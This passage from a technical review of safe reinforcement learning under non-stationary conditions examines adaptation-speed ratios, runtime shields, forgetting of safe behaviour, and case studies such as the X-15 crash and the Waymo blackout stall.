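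Thresholds don't always carry over to new data either. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set that monitor to interrupt 5% of successful attempts on one dataset. A monitor based on a neural network, set to the same 5%, interrupted 26.5% of successful attempts on new data.

Updating the threshold after deployment can help. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested a monitor that did this in simulation. The monitor's false-alarm rate stayed between 8.2% and 8.9% on most groups of tasks, but rose to 19–37% under compound drift, when failures became frequent. The updates have to leave out failed attempts. When they included them, the monitor treated failure as normal and flagged only 29% of failing attempts, compared with 94% when the updates used only successes.

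Limiting false alarms also delays warnings. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) compared several kinds of threshold and found that those with a guaranteed limit on false alarms led to much later failure predictions. A warning two seconds before a violation counts as a miss if the agent needs five seconds to slow down.

### Checking that the ratio predicts violations

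The test of the ratio is whether violations are more common above 1 than below it, on changes that played no part in setting it up:

1. Fix the encoder, the forecaster, the capacity and the threshold.
2. Collect new changes of context, with sizes, directions and starting points that cover what the agent will meet.
3. Run the agent with the ratio switched on but the response to it switched off.
4. For each change, record the highest ratio early enough for a response to work, and whether a violation followed.
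5. Compare the violation rates above and below 1, and in narrower bands if there are enough data.

If the true rate is 5% when the ratio is below 1 and 20% when it is above 1, the tester needs about 75 independent changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The response has to be off during testing because if the robot brakes after a warning and nothing happens, there is no way to tell from the log whether the warning was right. Switching the response off is too dangerous on a real road, so most of this testing has to be done in simulation. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues have a good method. They saved the complete state of the simulator and the robot's policy at many points in each attempt, then restored each state repeatedly to try different responses, restarting 128,340 times in all. In 3,000 checks, the restored robot always reproduced its original movement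 exactly.

Their results also show that a useless monitor can easily score well. Since all failures lasted until the time limit, a score that counted only elapsed time separated failures from successes perfectly. Even a deliberately reversed monitor did better than random alarms in all four settings where they tried it. The feasibility ratio should therefore have to beat several simple baselines, including an always-on warning and one based on the size of the last change.

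Comparing the ratio with the speed required alone is particularly informative. In the paper on adjustment speed, the speed available is a constant, so dividing by it doesn't alter which changes rank as more dangerous. A test of only the ranking would therefore check the forecast of the speed required but not the value used for the speed available. Testing that value means checking whether violations become common near a ratio of 1, rather than near 0.3 or 4.

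Neither paper reports a test of whether a ratio above 1 predicts a violation, in its main text or its appendices. In the paper on adjustment speed, Tomashevskiy calibrates the capacity on training runs and then measures whether the complete system reduces violations. That is a reasonable measure of the system, but every version with a safety mechanism uses the ratio, so the experiment has no comparison with a shield that has a fixed limit, which might have done as well. In the paper on adaptive safety constraints, Tomashevskiy compares the method with fixed constraints and with partial versions, but those comparisons also measure the outcome of intervening. The paper lists inaccurate forecasts and abrupt changes among the ways the method can fail.

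The adjustment-speed method, at least, should allow a first check without a new experiment. Its program logs the ratio, the context switches and the violations at every step of every run, including runs of the agent with no safety mechanism. The check would sort the violations in those runs by the ratio that preceded them. The final test would still need context changes that weren't used for calibration.

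## What goes wrong when the agent is too slow

A feasibility ratio above 1 indicates that an agent will fall behind, but the resulting harm can take different forms. Often it is a burst of violations that ends when the agent catches up. An agent that keeps learning may also lose safe behaviour it had before the change. Some systems lose control and do not regain it even after the change stops. If a thousand vehicles run the same software, a delay that would hardly matter in one can block streets across a city.

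### Violations during the transition

Just after a change, the agent still follows a policy suited to the old context. In the paper on adjustment speed, Tomashevskiy gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation at this stage:

probability of a violation ≤ α + L·δ

Here α is the probability of a violation in the old context, δ is the size of the shift, and L is a constant for how strongly the context affects safety. The bound assumes that the transition probabilities and the safety cost change at most in proportion to the change in context. Tomashevskiy sketches a proof but does not give it in full.

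The true probability stays below this straight line, but it need not rise in a straight line itself. Suppose the braking robot takes one friction reading on a dry road (μ = 0.8), with the usual error of 0.05, and sets its gap accordingly. Friction then drops before the next reading. The gap is too short if the reading was more than 1.25 times the new friction. The smallest L that keeps the line above the true probability is about 4.3:

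| Drop in friction | True probability of a violation | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 0.08 | 2.3% | 34% |
| 0.12 | 16% | 52% |
| 0.16 | 50% | 69% |
| 0.20 | 84% | 86% |

The robot's margin absorbs small drops almost completely, so doubling the drop from 0.08 to 0.16 makes a violation 22 times as likely. The bound is tight only for large drops. Where the drop starts also matters. On a wet road (μ = 0.4), even a drop of 0.08 leads to a violation half the time, and L has to be about 6.8. A single L for all roads has to hold on the worst one, so the bound is even looser on the others.

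Tomashevskiy also plotted the violation rate against the time since the last switch. For the agent with no safety mechanism, the curve had several spikes instead of one clear peak after the switch.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) provides cleaner evidence, with a million steps or more between changes. Its simulated robots lost and regained legs while the speed limit stayed the same. Violations rose at the start of each new condition, even for methods designed to respect the limit, because the robots' old way of keeping to it no longer worked with a different body.

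### Violations over a long run

If the context keeps changing, violations from successive transitions add up. Theorists have bounded the total for constrained MDPs, which limit the agent's expected cost. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, compare their results with an earlier bound by Ding and Lavaei. In that bound, the total violation over K episodes grows at most in proportion to

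K^(3/4) × B^(1/3)

where B is the variation budget for rewards, costs and transitions together. Eight times as much variation therefore doubles the bound. But if the context changes by the same amount in every episode, B is proportional to K, and the bound eventually exceeds the largest violation that is possible at all. It is informative over long runs only if B grows more slowly than K^(3/4), which means that the environment has to calm down over time.

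Wei and colleagues prove that their agent's lost reward grows with the variation budget but its total violation is zero. That total is a net figure, so an episode that stays 5 below the limit cancels one that exceeds it by 5. The zero-violation result also holds only when the number of episodes, K, is large enough. For a problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, in which some policy always stays 1 below the limit per episode, their theorem requires about 6 × 10⁵⁶ episodes.

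Cancellation makes little sense for accidents, because a collision avoided today does not undo yesterday's. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, therefore count only the amount by which each episode exceeds the limit. Over T episodes, they bound both this total and the lost reward by roughly

√T + C

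The quantity C, which they call corruption, measures how far the environment is from one that never changes. It adds up the distances between the average rewards or costs in each episode and those of the best-fitting fixed environment. It can differ enormously from the variation budget, as three ways of changing a single cost over 10,000 episodes show:

| Change in the cost | Variation budget | Corruption C |
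|---|---|---|
| Rises by 0.2 for 10 episodes, then returns | 0.4 | 2 |
| Rises by 0.2 halfway through and stays there | 0.2 | 1,000 |
| Alternates between two values 0.2 apart | about 2,000 | 1,000 |

A brief disturbance barely affects the corruption measure C, but a single lasting switch makes it grow in proportion to the length of the run. The bound then no longer guarantees that violations become rarer over time. C is therefore a poor measure for lasting changes, such as a road that freezes and stays frozen, though it works well for faults that come and go. Stradi and colleagues also let only the rewards and costs change, not the transition probabilities, so their model doesn't cover a robot whose brakes work less well on ice.

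Some dependence on C is unavoidable. As Stradi and colleagues explain, Mannor and others proved in 2009 that if constraints can change arbitrarily, no agent can guarantee that both its lost reward and its total violation grow more slowly than T. Lost reward is measured against the best fixed policy, chosen with hindsight, that meets the constraints on average.

In a simple constructed example, an agent has 1,000 steps and can either wait or go at each one. Waiting earns nothing and exactly meets the cost limit. For the first 500 steps, going earns 1 per step and exceeds the limit by 1. After that, going earns nothing, and its cost either drops to 1 below the limit or exactly meets it. If the cost drops below the limit, the best fixed policy is always to go, because the average cost then meets the limit. If it doesn't, the best fixed policy is never to go. An agent that goes in half of the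 first 500 steps gives up 250 units of reward in the first case or exceeds the limit by a total of 250 in the second. Going more or less often in those steps makes one of these losses larger.

Faster adaptation would not help this agent, because the information it needs doesn't exist until halfway through. It can still be safe by always waiting, but then it gets no reward. The theorem rules out guaranteeing both good performance and safety under arbitrary change, but not safety alone.

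### Losing safe behaviour learned earlier

An agent that updates its weights can adapt to a new context and, in doing so, forget how to behave in the old one. When the old context returns, the agent has to adapt again, perhaps with another burst of violations. Coursey and colleagues tested this in three simulated benchmarks:

- HalfCheetah, a running robot with a front and a back leg, loses one leg at a time and gets it back. It earns reward for speed, but each step above 3.21 m/s adds 1 to its cost.
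- Ant, a four-legged robot, loses two legs at a time under a limit of 2.62 m/s.
- A robot arm closes a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then does all three again. A coffee mug stands in the way, and the cost is the angle at which the mug tilts.

Each method was run with five random seeds, and the agents were told when each task began. An agent that had to detect the change itself would probably do worse, because detection adds a delay.

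Their measure of forgetting compares the reward an agent gets on returning to a task with the reward it had when it last left. They divide the difference by the total improvement in reward during training. At 0 the agent has lost nothing, and at 1 it has lost as much as it gained. On HalfCheetah, five of the eight methods gave these results:

| Method | Final reward | Total cost | Normalized forgetting |
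|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, standard learning that ignores cost | 2,079 | 7,368 | 0.242 |
| CPO, learning under a cost constraint | 1,536 | 496 | 0.588 |
| PPO + EWC, which protects old knowledge | 2,037 | 6,423 | 0.242 |
| Experience replay, which mixes in old data | 505 | 667 | 0.173 |
| Safe EWC, which protects old knowledge and penalises cost | 1,631 | 393 | 0.180 |

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to weights that earlier tasks depended on. Safe EWC also subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward. CPO had a 93% lower safety cost than PPO but forgot far more. Safe EWC forgot less than CPO and had a lower average safety cost, although its lead in safety cost is uncertain because the standard deviation of its cost was 452, which is larger than the average.

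These figures measure forgetting in terms of reward, so they don't show whether an agent forgot how to be safe. The arm tasks give better evidence of that. When the task changed from the tap to the button, CPO's violations jumped, although the rule about the mug was the same. They jumped again when the button task returned. The first jump could have happened without any forgetting, because the task was new, but the second is stronger evidence of forgetting because the agent had already practised pushing that button. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets its safety constraints when the reward changes.

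Safe EWC had no such jumps, but it completed only 14% of the arm tasks, compared with 85% for CPO. CPPO-PID had the lowest cost on these tasks and completed just 1% of them. The mug stands between the arm and its target, so an arm that rarely reaches the target has fewer chances to knock the mug over, and its low cost is weak evidence that it has remembered how to work safely.

Coursey and colleagues note that a running robot too clumsy to run cannot break a speed limit, so a poor policy is usually a safe one. On HalfCheetah, experience replay learned so slowly that it earned a quarter of PPO's reward, and its safety cost was less than a tenth of PPO's. Whether slow adaptation is dangerous therefore depends on whether the agent needs skill to cause harm, as in speeding, or to avoid it, as in braking on ice. Where harm takes skill, a period without harm after a change may only mean that the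 agent isn't yet good enough to cause any.

Two attempts to preserve safe behaviour more directly failed. One, CF-EWC, gives less protection to weights that were important in costly situations, so that the network can forget unsafe behaviour. Its cost on HalfCheetah was 6,294, almost the same as with ordinary EWC, so forgetting unsafe behaviour evidently isn't enough to preserve safe behaviour.

The other attempt added Safe EWC's penalty to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The results matched those of PPO + EWC in every reported digit. Coursey and colleagues suggest that the penalty was too weak, but it may have had no effect at all. A recorded cost doesn't depend on the network's current weights, so adding it to the loss leaves the gradient unchanged.

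Protecting old knowledge can also slow the next adaptation. The EWC penalty grows with every task and leaves the network less free to learn, an effect much like plasticity loss.

### Losing control although every fixed condition is stable

The braking robot always catches up once the rain stops getting heavier. Other systems pass a point of no return. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, describe how this can happen in the climate when conditions change too quickly, a process they call rate-dependent tipping. The system would be stable under each of the conditions along the way if the change paused there, but it can't follow when they change too fast. Their simplest example is

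dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

where x is the state of the system and λ is a condition that rises at rate r. The symbol μ stands for a fixed positive number here, not for friction.

When λ stays constant, the state x stops changing where (x + λ)² equals μ, which is at x = −λ − √μ and x = −λ + √μ. The lower point is stable, because x returns to it after a small push. The upper point is a barrier, and if x gets past it, x grows without limit. The two points are 2√μ apart whatever λ is, so no value of λ is more dangerous than any other.

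When λ rises, the stable point moves down at speed r, and x has to follow. The square term in dx/dt is never negative, so dx/dt is never below −μ, and x can move down no faster than μ. If r is greater than μ, x cannot keep up.

Measuring the state relative to the moving condition, as y = x + λ, gives the rest of the result:

dy/dt = y² − (μ − r)

If r is below μ, y can settle at −√(μ − r), and x then trails the stable point by a constant √μ − √(μ − r). As r approaches μ, the resting point and the barrier move towards each other, and they meet at the critical rate, r = μ. Above that rate dy/dt is always positive, so x escapes wherever it starts.

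The next table takes μ = 1 and starts the system at its stable point. In the last column, λ stops rising before x has passed the barrier, so x still returns:

| Rate r | If λ keeps rising | Largest total rise in λ that x survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | x trails by 0.29 | no limit |
| 0.9 | x trails by 0.68 | no limit |
| 1.01 | x escapes after 30 units of time | 29.7 |
| 1.1 | x escapes after 9.0 | 8.8 |
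| 2 | x escapes after 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Instant jump | (not applicable) | 2 |

When the rate of change is only 1% too high, the system appears to keep up for a long time, so a test lasting 20 units of time would miss the problem. The system can tolerate less total change when the change is faster.

A system that hasn't recovered from its last disturbance is even more fragile. If it starts at y = 0.5, halfway from the centre to the barrier, the critical rate falls from 1 to 0.75. Two changes in quick succession can therefore cause a loss of control that neither would cause alone.

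Ashwin and colleagues also show that a system's response to small disturbances can be a misleading guide to how fast a change it can follow. Near the stable point, a small disturbance dies away at a rate of 2√μ, and the barrier is 2√μ away. If the correction stayed proportional to the error all the way to the barrier, the system could follow a change at a rate of up to 2√μ × 2√μ = 4μ. The true limit is μ, a quarter of that, because the correction weakens relative to the error as the error grows. An engineer who tested an agent only with small disturbances and extrapolated could therefore overestimate the fastest change it can follow by a factor of four.

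The braking robot avoids this problem because its smoothing rule corrects a fixed fraction of the error, however large it is. Many physical systems can't do that. A motor has a top speed, and a control surface can move only so fast. Once a machine reaches its limit, a larger error no longer produces a stronger correction.

### The X-15 crash

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. A typical flight went from the thin air near the edge of space to a landing within about 12 minutes, and the effect of moving a control surface varied enormously over that range. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, to handle this variation.

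NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes a controller that compared the aircraft's rotation with what the pilot had asked for and moved the control surfaces to reduce the difference. Its gain was how far it moved them for a given difference. A high gain made the aircraft follow commands closely, but too high a gain made it oscillate. The controller therefore raised the gain until a slight oscillation appeared and lowered it when the oscillation became too large.

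At high altitude the control surfaces had hardly any effect, so the gain climbed to its maximum. During the descent their effect returned quickly, and the gain should have fallen just as quickly. But play in the mechanical linkage kept the controller from detecting small oscillations, so the gain fell late.

Suppose, for illustration, that the effect of the surfaces doubles every 4 seconds during the descent, while the controller needs 6 seconds to halve its gain. The strength of the correction is the gain times the effect of the surfaces, so it doubles every 12 seconds. If twice the initial strength is enough to make the aircraft oscillate dangerously, the oscillation starts after 12 seconds. If the aircraft had stayed at any one height, the gain would have had time to settle at a safe value.

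The controller was late to lower its gain, but for years this did little harm. It flew 65 times, and NASA found that its greatest advantage over fixed gains came during re-entry, when conditions changed most. But there were warnings on two flights, when the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll after the pilot's commands drove the system to its limits.

The 65th flight, on 15 November 1967, killed its pilot, Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give the sequence to the second:

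| Time after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 0 s | The motor of an experiment on the wing starts arcing and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
| 2 min 21 s | Adams reports that the pitch and roll dampers have disengaged |
| 3 min 54 s | Adams reports a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an upside-down dive |
| 4 min 30 s | The adaptive controller starts to oscillate and drives the surfaces back and forth at their top speed, 26° per second |
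| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft begins to break up |

Barshi and colleagues attribute the X-15's break-up to the loads from this oscillation, which lasted only 17 seconds. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only fatal one involving a crewed aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to slow adaptation. The MH-96 was known to oscillate when its gain was near the maximum, and a gain that falls late in a steep dive fits that pattern. But the aircraft was already in serious trouble for other reasons. Barshi and colleagues think ground control could very likely have saved the flight by calling off the mission when the malfunctions appeared. They also think Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by switching off the adaptive controller when he changed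 to manual control.

An earlier reconstruction, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, puts more weight on the controller's design. It simulated the flight with a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the two combined pitch and roll surfaces. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading by about 15°, departed from its path near the peak, and went into a spinning dive. The MH-96 couldn't recover because adjusting its gains, however quickly, was not enough to make up for a fault on one side of the aircraft.

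When Dydek and colleagues replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft survived the same fault and completed its manoeuvre. They conclude that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such a controller. One simulated fault can't support so broad a claim, and the simulation differs from the real flight in important ways. They write that the electrical disturbance in the accident degraded control only slightly, and Adams did recover from the spin.

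Modern designs have speed limits too. Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky prove in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling* that their controller keeps an aircraft's motion within bounds, provided that its commands vary slowly enough. An engineer relying on such a proof still has to check that the commands in a real flight meet this condition.

The accident also shows the danger of trusting a record from milder conditions. NASA (2015) reports that the wing experiment had flown on the X-15 without trouble before, but only at lower altitudes. Its motor contained a high-voltage part that arced only in thin air. Engineers also knew about the controller's oscillation and considered it harmless, and it was harmless until it coincided with other failures. Jeb Orr, who worked on the later review, warned that designers relying on simulation alone might not have found this case. The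 reviewers explained the oscillation with describing-function analysis, an older pencil-and-paper method for predicting when a control system with limits will oscillate.

### When a whole fleet stalls

A delay can also become dangerous when many agents have it at once. On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights across a third of the city. Waymo's robotaxis stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on. According to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025), the stopped cars added to the gridlock, and Waymo suspended its service until Sunday evening.

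Waymo had already programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and by its own count they successfully handled 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut, as Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports. But the cars sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. These requests are usually rare, but during the power cut there were so many that Waymo could not answer them in time, according to the company's statement in Smart Cities Dive.

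A simple queue shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose 20 people answer requests and each answer takes half a minute, so that together they can handle 40 per minute. A car waits until it gets its answer and then drives on until its next request. All the numbers are invented:

| Situation | Cars | Driving time between requests | Wait for an answer | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1,000 | 100 min | 0.5 min | 5 |
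| Power cut | 1,000 | 10 min | 15 min | 600 |
| Power cut, larger fleet | 2,000 | 10 min | 40 min | 1,600 |
| Power cut, half as many requests per car | 1,000 | 20 min | 5 min | 200 |

If each car needs help every ten minutes, the staff can keep only 400 cars moving, and any additional cars join the queue. A test with one car at a dark traffic light would show a half-minute wait and miss this problem. The system's adaptation speed depends on both the fleet and its staff, so it has to be measured with many cars needing help at once.

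The power cut also disrupted mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) describes the wider risk that an earthquake, flood or fire could cut cars off from their human supervisors and leave hundreds of them stuck in the streets. Asking a person for help is a sensible response to uncertainty, but it works badly when the event that causes the uncertainty also disrupts communication.

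One way to tell slow adaptation from a gap in what the agent has learned is to ask whether more time alone would have solved the problem. It would have for a car waiting at a dark light. The car already knew the right manoeuvre and would have moved on once it got an answer, so its long wait was slow adaptation. But the flood of requests came from a gap. The cars had a rule for a dark light but too little information about a region-wide outage, and waiting longer at the next junction would not have supplied it.

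During the power outage, Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. On 23 December, three days after the power failed, it announced a software update that would give the whole fleet more context about regional power cuts. With that context, the cars should send fewer requests during an outage. In the constructed queue, halving the requests frees 400 of the 600 stranded cars.

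## What to do when an agent cannot keep up

When an agent's feasibility ratio is above 1, its operators can widen its safety margin, speed up its adaptation, expose it to less of the change, or give the decision to a simpler program or a person. Which of these works depends mainly on whether the change is a drift, a predictable switch, or an unpredictable switch.

### Wider margins

A wider margin lets the agent make larger errors before it becomes unsafe. The braking robot normally keeps a gap of 1.25 times its estimated stopping distance. Its ratio in the rain was 2.3 with a step size of 0.5 and friction of μ = 0.3. The table shows the effect of a longer gap at the same speed of 10 m/s. The last column assumes that the robot's estimate was exactly right before a sudden drop in friction.

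| Gap as a multiple of stopping distance | Gap | Ratio in the rain | Lowest friction the gap covers after a sudden drop from 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 21.2 m | 2.3 | 0.24 |
| 1.3 | 22.1 m | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 | 25.5 m | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 34.0 m | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Raising the multiple from 1.25 to 1.5 makes the gap 20% longer and cuts the ratio by about 80%. The ratio falls this much because noise had used up most of the old margin. At 1.25 the robot tolerates an error of 0.075 in its friction estimate, and noise takes up 0.058 of that, leaving 0.017 for lag. The longer gap adds another 0.075, all of it available for lag.

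The longer gap takes up road space, and in dense traffic another driver may pull into it, leaving the robot too close again. A wider margin helps much less against a switch. To stop in time after friction suddenly falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the robot would need to keep a gap of twice its dry-road stopping distance while the road was still dry.

### Policies that need no adaptation

A wide enough margin makes a policy robust, meaning that it stays safe in every context its designers consider plausible. Its required adaptation speed is then zero. The braking robot, for example, could always assume μ = 0.3 and keep a gap of 17.0 m. The drawback is that on a dry road this gap is more than double the 8.0 m it would otherwise keep.

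The robot is protected only while the designers' assumption holds. If ice brought μ down to 0.1, the robot would need 51 m to stop. Designers often train a robust policy against an opponent that chooses the disturbances. In *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) warn that such policies may overfit to the worst case and perform unpredictably in other cases.

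A policy that stays fixed can still perform badly when its context changes. In *How Reinforcement Learning Systems Fail and What to do About It*, Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues trained a policy for a simulated web service on one pattern of requests and then ran it on others. Compared with policies trained for those patterns, its tail latency (the response time that only the slowest 5% of requests exceed) was 188% higher in one case and 38% higher in another.

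### Shields that tighten as the ratio rises

A permanently wide margin is wasteful while the context is stable. Tomashevskiy's two methods that use the ratio therefore restrict the agent further only when the ratio goes above 1. Both use a shield, a component that estimates the safety cost of each proposed action and replaces the action if the cost is above a threshold τ. In the paper on adjustment speed, Tomashevskiy lowers the threshold in a straight line as the ratio ρ rises:

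τ = τ₀ − λ × max(0, ρ − 1)

Here τ₀ is the normal threshold and λ sets how strongly the shield tightens. The method in the paper on adaptive safety constraints, LILAC+, divides instead of subtracting:

τ = (B/N) / (1 + αR + β × max(0, ρ − 1))

B is the safety budget, the total cost the agent may still incur, and N is the number of steps left. R is a predicted risk based on traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise, while α and β are weights. The next table compares the two rules for a normal threshold of 0.3, with λ = 0.1, β = 0.5 and R = 0, all invented:

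| Ratio | Threshold, subtracting | Threshold, dividing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or below | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 6 | −0.20 | 0.09 |

The rules hardly differ up to a ratio of 2. At 4, the subtracting rule allows only actions with no predicted cost, and above 4 it allows none, assuming costs can't be negative. The fallback then drives the car for as long as the forecast stays that high. One bad forecast can therefore hurt performance much more under the subtracting rule than under the other.

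LILAC+ also has limits on the gap ahead, the time to collision, the gap for merging and the closing speed. It adjusts these limits to the forecast context and tightens them when the ratio exceeds 1. An action has to satisfy all the constraints.

When the shield in the adjustment-speed paper rejects an action, it substitutes the one with the lowest estimated cost, whether or not it permits any action. The threshold therefore affects only how often the shield replaces an action, and the safety of the replacement depends on how well the shield ranks the actions. Its estimates come from gaps, times to collision and the risk of overlap with other vehicles, which remain meaningful when traffic gets denser. If the road becomes slippery, the estimates could be badly wrong, because a given gap is no longer as safe as it was.

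Tomashevskiy also uses the ratio to change what the agent learns. Training subtracts a penalty of β_AS × max(0, ρ − 1) × (estimated cost) from the reward, where β_AS sets the penalty's strength, so the agent learns to avoid risky actions when the ratio is high. The penalty changes the agent's behavior only as fast as the agent learns, whereas the shield acts on the next step.

### Results with LILAC+

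Tomashevskiy tested LILAC+ on a simulated car that has to merge onto a highway while the traffic and the sensor noise change. These are the averages under the strongest changes, from 30 runs with 10 random seeds:

| Method | Violations | Reward | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 | 1,857 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 | 2,024 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 | 1,913 |

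Fixed constraints, which do not use information about the context, removed 97% of the violations, and the adaptive constraints in LILAC+ removed two thirds of the rest. The fixed constraints lowered reward by about 0.4 units for each violation they prevented. Moving from fixed to adaptive constraints lowered it by about 3 units for each additional violation prevented, which may still be worthwhile when a violation can mean a crash.

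The comparison includes only one setting of the fixed constraints. A stricter setting might also have reached 1.55 violations, perhaps with a similar loss of reward. But LILAC+ kept less clearance than the fixed constraints and still had fewer violations, which is some evidence that it was cautious at better-chosen moments rather than more cautious overall.

The paper reports an average of 1.55 violations with an oddly small standard deviation of 0.01. The number of violations in one run is a whole number, and whole numbers that average 1.55 have a standard deviation of at least about 0.5. Each run's figure is presumably already an average, perhaps over many episodes, in which case single episodes vary far more than the table suggests.

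We cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from the speed constraint. Tomashevskiy ran an ablation, a test that removes parts of the method to see what each contributes, and reports that the full method had fewer violations than the partial versions. But the text and tables give no number for the speed constraint alone. Removing that constraint would still leave the ratio ρ in the formula for the budget threshold. A clean test would set ρ to 1 everywhere and change nothing else.

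Tomashevskiy describes these results as support for the mechanisms in one simulated task, not as a general safety guarantee. According to the paper, the method can fail when forecasts are bad, when changes are abrupt, or when no safe action is available.

### Results with the adjustment-speed shield

The experiment in the adjustment-speed paper comes closer to testing the ratio by itself. It uses the same merging task and four versions of the agent, each with 10 random seeds. The table gives violation rates with 95% confidence intervals:

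| Version | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Worst 1,000 steps of the run | Steps 3,000–5,000 after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 0.0690 ± 0.0069 | 0.0840 ± 0.0039 | 0.0698 ± 0.0054 |
| Reward penalty only | 0.0560 ± 0.0218 | 0.0415 ± 0.0267 | 0.0598 ± 0.0054 |
| Shield only | 0.0510 ± 0.0118 | 0.0335 ± 0.0167 | 0.0308 ± 0.0064 |
| Both | 0.0440 ± 0.0103 | 0.0535 ± 0.0098 | 0.0402 ± 0.0031 |

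Taken at face value, the results show that the shield is the useful part. Adding the reward penalty to it lowered the early rate from 0.0510 to 0.0440, a difference well within the uncertainty. It also raised the late rate from 0.0308 to 0.0402, which probably isn't due to chance. Tomashevskiy suggests that the two mechanisms interact because both influence the same behaviour.

The first and last columns can't separate the period just after a switch from the period after the agent has recovered, because about 500 further switches fall within each early window. Tomashevskiy also tried less frequent switching, but even the lowest rate, a 1% chance per step, puts about ten switches in each window. A chance of 1 in 10,000 per step would leave about 90% of the early windows free of further switches, but the runs would have to be much longer than the 20,000 steps in this experiment, which would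 contain only two switches on average.

Two of the table's columns also contradict each other. An early window is 1,000 steps long, so the average over early windows can't be higher than the worst 1,000 steps of the run. But for the shield alone, the early rate is 0.0510 and the worst is 0.0335, and the version with only the reward penalty has the same problem. At least one of these columns must come from different data or a different formula from the one in the paper. Until someone resolves this, the small differences between versions mean little. The shield more than halved the late violation rate, which doesn't depend on the worst-window figures.

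The paper reports no reward figures, so a car that avoided violations by driving very slowly could have scored just as well. Tomashevskiy leaves fuller reward figures and tests in more environments to future work. He claims to reduce violations specifically around context changes, and says the theoretical guarantee depends on how accurate the cost estimates are.

### A shield without the ratio

An obvious comparison is the shield in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), which adapts to the traffic but does not account for how fast the agent can adapt. It divides the remaining safety budget by the remaining steps and lowers the resulting threshold when traffic is dense or its density has just changed. Across four simulated driving tasks, it reduced the average collision rate by 92%, from 0.0822 to 0.0069.

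Some of the data for this result appears to contain a copying error. In the merging task, three of the unshielded agent's collision rates have the same digits as its minimum distances, such as 0.1992 and 19.92, with identical error ranges. Without that task, the average still falls from 0.0723 to 0.0052, so the main finding holds.

The paper gives no reward figures, and it measures collisions while the other two papers count violations, so the three methods can't be ranked. But the paper shows that a shield can do very well without the feasibility ratio. Anyone who wants to show that the ratio adds something should compare it with a shield of this kind.

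A shield based on a budget can let an agent take one extremely risky action late in a task because it was careful earlier. Suppose the agent has a budget of 10 for 100 steps, so the threshold starts at 0.1. If the first 90 steps use none of the budget, the threshold rises to 1 with ten steps left. If the agent still uses none, the threshold reaches 10 at the final step. A fixed ceiling on the threshold would prevent this.

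### Preparing for the next context

How fast an agent adapts matters less if it prepares before the context changes. In the paper on proactive constraints, Tomashevskiy forecasts a region of plausible contexts and looks for actions that would be safe throughout it. At each step, the method samples sequences of steering, throttle and brake commands and predicts the car's path under each. It keeps the sequences whose predicted clearance stays positive even in the least favourable contexts it tries, then chooses the one with the best progress and smoothness. If none qualifies, the car brakes and stays in its lane.

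The next table adds the rewards, and two simpler versions for comparison, to the collision rates given earlier:

| Version | Collision rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 17.52% | 10.47 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 |
| Constraint for the present context | 2.74% | 10.91 |
| With forecast | 2.03% | 10.51 |
| With forecast and calibrated region | 0.21% | 11.73 |

The safest version also earned the most reward, probably because collisions reduce it. Making an agent safer doesn't always reduce its performance, at least when the unprotected agent drives as badly as this one. That agent crashed in about 5.5% of cases even when the context never changed, and the full method reduced that to 0.21%. With a 50% chance of a new context in each episode, the rates were 17.8% and 0.6%. These are relative reductions of 96% and 97%, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on the context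 changing.

Foresight is also a doubtful explanation for the results. The context in this experiment changes only between episodes, so the car's next ten steps all take place in the current context. But as the formulas are written, the method checks the tenth step against the forecast for the tenth episode from now. It therefore requires safety in a wider range of contexts than the car will meet during those steps. The method may work because it is robust, which would explain why widening the region helped so much more than forecasting its centre.

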